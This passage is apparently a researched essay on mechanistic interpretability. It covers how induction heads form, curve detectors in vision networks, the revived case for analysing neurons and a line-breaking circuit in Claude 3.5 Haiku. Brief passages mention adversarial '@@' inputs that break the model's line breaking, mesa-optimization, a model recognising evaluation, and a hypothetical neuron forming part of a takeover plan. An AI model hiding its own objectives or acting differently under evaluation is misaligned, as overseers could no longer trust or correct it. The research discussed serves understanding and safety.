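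Their two-layer attention-only transformer quickly learned that the answer was one of the two labels it had just seen. It then stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, with a loss of about 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. The loss then dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

To find out what had delayed the model's learning, Singh and colleagues fixed the activations of parts of the circuit at the values a perfect circuit would produce. They did this from the first step of training and let the model learn everything else. They called the method clamping and took the idea from optogenetics, a technique for controlling the activity of neurons in living animals.

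| Part supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step (attending to the previous token and copying it forward) | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Everything except copying the label to the output | Smooth decline with no plateau |
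| Only copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first-layer step and copying the label | Close to a smooth decline |

From this they identified three parts that have to be learned together: the first-layer step, the matching of the current character to the earlier one, and the copying of the label to the output. Researchers had already suspected that the first two depended on each other, but many had assumed that copying was easy to learn.

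Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a model in which three quantities are multiplied together. In a version with single numbers, training has to make the product abc equal to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) · bc. This is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1, and 90 times as large when a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1. Because each number has little effect on the product while the others are small, all three grow very slowly at first and then speed up each other's growth, which can make the loss change abruptly without an abrupt cause.

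The three parts also explained why the timing depended on the data. When the researchers used more kinds of character, the matching took longer to learn but the copying didn't. When they used more labels, only the copying took longer. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model's loss, so someone looking only at the overall loss couldn't have told them apart.

All eight of the model's second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree, though one was enough to solve the task. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well without it. When the researchers left only one second-layer head active throughout training, the model still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but more slowly. The extra heads apparently sped up learning, even though the trained model could solve the task without most of them.

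*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an even smaller case, a transformer whose training can be described by changes in 19 numbers. Three of them grew large, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head still formed, slightly sooner than before.

Both experiments used tasks that a model can solve by induction, so they help explain how the circuit forms but don't measure how much it contributes in a model trained on ordinary text.

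### What determines when the heads form

For ordinary text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found a surprisingly simple rule, which they report in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small models with different settings and also examined Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved snapshots. The number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form is approximately

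N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of text passages the model processes before each update of its weights, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. The size of the model, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

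This helps explain why the phase change came at about the same time in Olsson and colleagues' models despite their very different sizes. Those models all used passages of 8,192 tokens and, for about the first two billion tokens, a similar number of tokens per update. The agreement across sizes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because any other ability whose timing depends on the same settings would also appear at the same time in all of them. Attention patterns that follow grammar may well be an example, since Aoyama and colleagues mention earlier work in which batch size had a similar effect on when models develop them.

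The rule gives too low a figure for the small models in the 2022 paper, about 0.4 billion tokens, while Olsson and colleagues report 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may arise because the formula marks only the start of the rise, while the reported range covers the whole window. The passages used to train those models were also longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues tried, and the slow increase in the learning rate may have delayed the induction heads.

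Whether induction heads form also depends on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When about 10% of tokens were such recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed only 10 or 20% of the time. Reliability had more than twice as much effect as frequency. This makes sense, because an induction head is only useful if the token that followed last time tends to follow again.

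Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples responsible for induction heads in four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each example had contributed to a head's induction behaviour, then repeated the relevant part of training with up to 10% of the examples removed or duplicated. Removing the most influential examples delayed or hindered the heads' formation, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. The influential examples were highly repetitive: XML and LaTeX files, database entries, and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The heads still ended up about equally strong in every version, so the models could also learn induction from the rest of the text.

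In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, which Chen and colleagues present as direct causal evidence that the two are linked. It is good evidence, but the researchers intervened on the training text, not on the heads. A file full of repeated XML tags might teach a model several ways to use earlier text, and induction heads would be only one of them. In-context learning and induction heads could therefore still have a common cause, as Olsson and colleagues worried.

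### Do the same heads stay?

A flat score after the phase change could suggest that the circuit stays in place once it forms. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined ten snapshots of each of three models with roughly a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other token.

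Induction appeared early in all three models, but the heads responsible for it changed during training. Of all the heads that qualified either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, about a third qualified at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from above 150 on this scale to 3 and 1. In OLMo, all the early heads still qualified at the end, and the set changed only because more heads qualified later.

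Xu's removal experiments complicate this somewhat. Some of the heads that lost the induction pattern became duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still damaged the model's performance. These heads may have taken on a different role in the same circuit. A researcher who scores only the finished model's induction heads would miss both the heads that dropped out and those that changed roles. Olsson and colleagues had considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

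### Induction heads in other language models

Olsson and colleagues trained all the models they studied, but others have found induction heads in models trained elsewhere. Tom Lieberum applied Olsson and colleagues' definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. When he gave the models the opening paragraph of Harry Potter twice, one head in the largest GPT-2 and one in a GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters were especially clear examples. At almost every token of the second copy, these heads attended to the token that came next in the first copy.

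Together with Redwood's small models and the three that Xu studied, these models cover a wide range of developers, datasets and sizes. Induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but most of them are in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models.

The mechanism can vary too, as with the position-copying that GPT-2 may use. In Singh and colleagues' networks, several previous-token heads fed several induction heads, and part of the information travelled through the values, a route that hardly mattered in the two-layer model of the *Framework* paper. Convergence on the behaviour isn't very surprising, since all the models learn to predict text, text repeats itself, and continuing repetitions lowers the loss. It would be more interesting if they converged on the same weights, but researchers have checked for that in far fewer models.

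### Curve detectors in other networks and in brains

The claim about curves is just as broad but has much less evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported curve-detecting neurons in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They showed examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different designs. They had also seen a couple of familiar low-level features, including curves, in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. But the essay doesn't give the number of models examined or a score that a neuron had to reach to count as a curve detector, whereas induction heads have a numerical test.

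Olah and colleagues noted that two neurons in different networks can respond to many of the same photographs but detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. To rule this out, researchers would still need to characterize the neurons in each network thoroughly, then check whether the same pattern of weights produces them. The OpenAI group intended to do more of this work and planned three articles on curves, covering behaviour, circuits and comparisons between models. The first two were published, but the comparison does not seem to have appeared.

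The best independent evidence comes from neuroscientists and predates *Zoom In*. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested AlexNet for a kind of shape tuning found in V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp bulge at the upper left. Earlier experiments had measured this in monkeys with 362 images of simple shapes, and Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet the same images.

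They described each unit with the model used for the monkey neurons. For a point on the outline with curvature c, at angle θ around the shape's centre, the predicted response is proportional to

exp(−(c − c₀)² / 2s_c²) · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2s_θ²)

where c₀ and θ₀ are the preferred curvature and angle, and s_c and s_θ set how quickly the response falls off. Many AlexNet units fitted this about as well as good examples from V4 did. Training was necessary for this: in a copy of the network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none reached the top of the trained network's range.

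A V4 neuron keeps its preferences when the shape moves, so a good fit at one position wasn't enough. One unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer had a correlation of 0.78 with the model for shapes in the centre of its view. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded strongly, but its preferences among them were almost unrelated to the earlier ones. Only units in the last four of AlexNet's eight layers typically matched or approached V4 neurons in keeping their preferences.

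So a network trained only to name objects develops a sensitivity to curved outlines like that in a monkey's brain. This supports the idea that curvature is a natural thing for a visual system to represent. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1's curve detectors in particular recur elsewhere. The V4 model concerns where a curve lies on a whole shape, and the AlexNet units that kept their preferences best were late in the network. The curve detectors in 3b, by contrast, are early and respond to a curve whatever object it belongs to. The OpenAI group also pointed to an experiment on a single neuron in a macaque's V4, in which one of the optimized images that excited it most was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards, a little like combing. The group considered this weak evidence.

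Unlike the study of the phase change, the curve papers describe a network only after training. They don't show when InceptionV1's curve detectors formed, whether the detectors for small curves in 3a came before those for larger curves in 3b, or whether the network's accuracy changed as they formed. A researcher could find out by retraining the network, saving copies along the way, and running the test with drawn curves on each copy.

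## What the two cases were taken to prove

Researchers disagreed about whether the neurons in a vision network track anything a person could describe. In its first article on curves, the OpenAI group aimed only to persuade sceptics that at least curve detectors exist, which it thought would be a substantial step forward. The group would have counted even a more precise disagreement as progress.

The group believed that if every neuron were meaningful, and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It immediately added that not every neuron is meaningful. The ten curve detectors are good evidence that some neurons are, but the group didn't choose them at random, so we can't use them to estimate how many others are.

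Olsson and colleagues also had the larger goal of reverse-engineering the most advanced language models, which have billions or trillions of parameters. They couldn't read the algorithms of such models from the weights, so they tried to build a case from indirect evidence. They compared this to how neuroscientists learn about a brain by watching it develop and studying patients with injuries. They graded the strength of their evidence because they expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted researchers to get used to publishing it even when it was inconclusive.

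### The grades for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and the stronger claim that they account for most of it. They graded each claim separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLP layers, and large models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence for its weaker claim, that induction heads account for some in-context learning, as strong and causal in small models, both attention-only and with MLP layers. In large models, it rated this evidence as medium, partly correlational and partly mechanistic. The stronger claim was that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The paper rated the evidence for it as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational in large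 models.

Each of these overall grades reflects the best single argument, so "medium" for large models doesn't mean that several medium arguments agree. For the stronger claim about large models, only the timing of the phase change earned a "medium". The researchers rated the experiment with smeared keys as weak evidence about large models, and they had no head-removal experiments for them. They counted the translation and pattern-matching heads only as showing that the claim was plausible, and the extrapolation from small models only as an analogy.

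Olsson and colleagues' rating of the mechanistic evidence for the weaker claim as strong even in small models with MLP layers looks generous, since they said in the same section that they couldn't reverse-engineer induction heads in such models. Their argument starts from how the heads behave. A head that finds earlier matches and copies what followed is using a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past cases. Such a method improves with more cases, so induction heads should help more as a text gets longer. This is a sound reason to think that they contribute something, but it doesn't depend on knowing how the weights produce the behaviour.

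The researchers described their whole case as preliminary and circumstantial. Any reader who concluded that induction heads had been shown to explain in-context learning in large models went further than they did, and later experiments on few-shot tasks justify the researchers' caution.

### From 50,000 parameters to billions

Rohin Shah considered the hand-built curve network a good validation of the overall method, but noted that 50,000 parameters is still far from the billions in large language models. The largest model Olsson and colleagues studied has 13 billion parameters, 260,000 times as many as the curve circuit.

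The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much there is to explain. The curve circuit has a short description because its weights repeat at different rotations. Induction has a similar symmetry, which may be one answer to Shah's question about what equivariance would look like in language. Suppose we take a random sequence of tokens and swap every "cat" with "dog". An ideal induction head's predictions would change in the same way:

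f(π · x) = π · f(x)

Here x is the sequence, f(x) is the head's effect on the logits, and π is any relabelling of the tokens. This is why the short phrase "match the same token" can summarize a table with 2.5 billion entries, though trained heads follow the rule only approximately.

Much of what a language model learns has no such symmetry. We can't infer which city a model has stored for Peru from how it stores the capital of France. Researchers might discover one mechanism for looking up capitals, but they would still have to list the capitals one by one. Even if the method worked perfectly, a complete description of a large model could be extremely long.

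### Were the cases too easy?

Both groups chose favourable cases, but their methods did more than confirm expectations. The same techniques uncovered high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had predicted. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Induction heads were also a discovery, because Elhage and colleagues simplified the models in advance without knowing which algorithm they would find.

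In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to study things that a model does consistently well and that come up often in its training, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. This is sensible advice for finding mechanisms, but successes chosen this way will make networks look easier to understand than they are. Safety researchers also have less freedom to choose, because the behaviour they worry about may be rare or inconsistent.

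### Months of work on ten neurons

The OpenAI group first estimated that understanding the curve family would take a week. It took months, and by the end the group thought a complete investigation would fill a book. At a rate of ten neurons every three months, the same team would need 250 years to study the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1.

The group replied that understanding the basics takes much less time. An online tool could show a neuron's feature visualization and example photographs within seconds. The researchers said they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance and had spent the months on the details.

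That was true of the curve neurons, but first impressions may have been badly wrong about the best-known polysemantic neuron in the same network, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who led the curve articles, argued that the group had misread this neuron and the other famous examples of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a passage in which Cammarata returns to a grid of images he had already seen hundreds of times, spends a few seconds wondering what single thing the neuron might detect, and decides that it is a V-shape.

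There is some evidence for this beyond cats and cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Cat legs, which Olah and colleagues had also listed among the things that excite it, are a less obvious fit.

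If Cammarata is right, the group's first impression of this neuron misled much of the field for six years, but his own view also rests on a quick look and could be wrong. A better test would be to draw V-shapes at many angles and widths and round off their points in stages, as the group did with drawn angles for 3b:379. That would take much longer than a quick look, so the group's answer to the worry about labour is weaker than it sounds.

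### Features in place of neurons

Polysemantic neurons and MLP layers were the main technical obstacles to extending the two cases. For several years, most researchers responded by changing the units they analyzed. Sparse autoencoders replaced neurons with learned features, and Gorton used them to find curve detectors that the original study had missed. Gao and colleagues instead changed the model, training transformers with most weights fixed at zero to make their circuits easier to understand.

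An attribution graph uses learned features to diagram a model's computation on one prompt. It shows which features were active and how strongly each one excited or inhibited the others. Researchers still name the parts and then trace the connections, as the OpenAI group did with curves. But an attribution graph describes a single input, whereas the weights leading into a curve detector are the same for every image.

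Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The study resembles both of the original cases. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten more, including the space and the full stop. That makes 52, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens, not individual characters, so it has to work out the count itself.

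Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to different ranges of the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. They call these features "quite analogous" to curve detectors, because both groups represent a continuous quantity using separate members that each cover a range of values.

They also described the count without dividing it into features. They averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. The curve closely resembles the loop that Fel and colleagues found for curve orientation in InceptionV1, except that it has two ends instead of forming a closed loop. It also has ripples, so features far apart on it can be more alike than features a moderate distance apart. Olah had predicted these ripples, and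 Gorton had observed them in features that detect curves.

Attention heads then compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. A head's QK matrix rotates one of the two curves so that a count i lines up with a line width slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends strongly to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. One head can't measure the remaining space precisely, so the model combines several that respond at different distances from the limit.

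To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count inside the model while leaving the text alone:

new activation = original activation − average for the true count + average for a chosen count

Making this change in the six dimensions alone was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The OpenAI group's causal argument for curve detectors has no comparable step.

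The researchers also used what they had learned to find inputs that would fool the model. They noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, attend instead to "@@", a marker used in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the model's line breaking went wrong. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most left the line break as the model's top prediction, and the pairs that disrupted it badly were mostly related to code. The researchers had found a surprising mistake by the whole model by studying a few heads, which the curve study did not try to do.

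The study also provides evidence on whether sparse autoencoders find real divisions or just cut a continuous quantity into as many pieces as their size allows. Gurnee and colleagues trained feature dictionaries of different sizes and got features with very similar ranges, although some features split according to line width. They suspect that the start of the line fixes where the ranges fall. A circle of orientations has no starting point, so the extra curve detectors that Gorton found could still be partly a product of the method.

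Gurnee and colleagues warn that features can make an explanation needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". Describing the count as one curve made the algorithm much simpler, but they needed the features to find that curve. Their first attempts without features went badly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They still hadn't established how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, and they relied entirely on features to explain how it predicts the next word.

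### Neurons again

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata's essay challenges the history of the curve research most directly, because he helped propose the explanation he now rejects.

*Zoom In* had illustrated superposition with one circuit, which spreads a car detector's signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. If the network were storing the car signal there, later neurons should combine those dog neurons to recover it. Cammarata now says that none of them do, and that he never saw another such circuit. He thinks many apparently unrelated responses come from a neuron gradually extending its role to related things. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

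Cammarata also trained an improved version of InceptionV1, keeping the size and training data the same but changing the architecture in ways designed to help deep networks learn. His group had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He puts the share in the new version's last layer at 99 to 100%. If that holds up, the curve detectors were not a rare case of interpretable neurons in a network of this kind. But the result applies to the redesigned network, and the original's last layer is still hard to interpret.

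Cammarata's figures for language models are more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative outputs, and he counts each direction as a separate pole. His team at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but, as thezvi points out, the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison with GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. He acknowledges that the percentage depends heavily on how broadly one defines a single meaning.

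A companion study applies a more demanding set of tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and then checked what could be done with each description. Their tests have close counterparts in the curve research:

- **Predicting responses:** a model that had read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
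- **Imitating the neuron:** token-by-token simulations of its strong responses recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.
- **Producing a strong stimulus:** the agents could write text that excited neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The agents do the kind of work that took the OpenAI group months, so they address the labour problem better than relying on first impressions does. But the first result is easier to achieve than it may seem. Suppose a neuron responds only to ski resorts in Colorado but is described only as responding to "Colorado". That description would distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text very well, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron responds to passages about Colorado's elections. The simulation test is more informative because it measures how well a description can replace the neuron inside the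 model.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can learn a lot by focusing on strong responses, as the OpenAI group did when it weighted 3b:379's activations by their size. The result doesn't show that weak responses can be safely ignored on every input. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

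A neuron's effect on the model's output can explain some cases where it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron raises the probability of "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The OpenAI group had similarly checked curve detectors by looking at which later neurons received their output.

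### From parts to whole models

Neel Nanda, who worked on both of the Anthropic papers on induction heads and is now at Google DeepMind, is less impressed by Cammarata's return to neurons. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose.

Nanda's deeper worry, according to Hindustan Times, is that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does but cannot guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that recognizes pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the problem applies to both original cases. An induction head would continue a repeated poem and a repeated password by the same rule. Even someone who understood the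 head perfectly would need to know what the rest of the model does to say whether the model would reveal the password.

Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer limits what the neighbouring answers can be. In passages that thezvi quotes, he suggests that it may be easier to map a whole network than to search a mass of unexplained neurons for something as vague as "deception". The curve research gives a small example: once the group had identified the curve detectors, it could read the weights of the circle detectors that use them. But a wrong answer in a crossword also spoils the answers around it. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

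### What use was any of this for safety?

Researchers did not find or fix a dangerous behaviour in a model in either case. The OpenAI group did build a prototype that used curve neurons to trace outlines in images, including those of butterflies, but expected conventional software designed for the job to work better.

Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their motive for studying induction heads. They thought studying the phase change might help researchers understand how harmful abilities could appear suddenly. In-context learning also interested them because it lets a model's behaviour change after training while its weights stay the same. Some researchers had feared that this ability might come from mesa-optimization, in which a model develops an internal process that pursues its own objective. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of that, and thought induction heads were the main mechanism,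 at least in small models. This is mildly reassuring about the small models, but it is little evidence of what much larger ones might develop.

Several of the field's later disappointments involved maps of learned features, which neither case relied on. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post from September 2026, describes how hopes for these maps rose in 2023 and faded over the next two years. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, features turned out to be vaguer than they had looked, and attempts to use them for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. These failures count against a popular way of extending the two cases to large models, but not against the cases themselves.

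The post also says that researchers looked for neurons that matched single concepts and quickly learned that nothing like that existed. That is too strong a claim about neural networks in general, because the curve detectors come close to matching a single concept.

In a late 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind had changed how it chooses projects and now measures its progress on testable tasks that stand in for important safety problems in current models. His first example was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being evaluated. By this standard, the curve and induction studies achieved little. But the standard is about which research is most useful now, so someone could accept it completely and still agree that both mechanisms work as described.

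Full reverse engineering remains a distant goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved problems. Its contributors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Cammarata's results have since made some researchers more hopeful, but thezvi, who thinks the essay is an important advance, doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon, let alone make AI systems safe.
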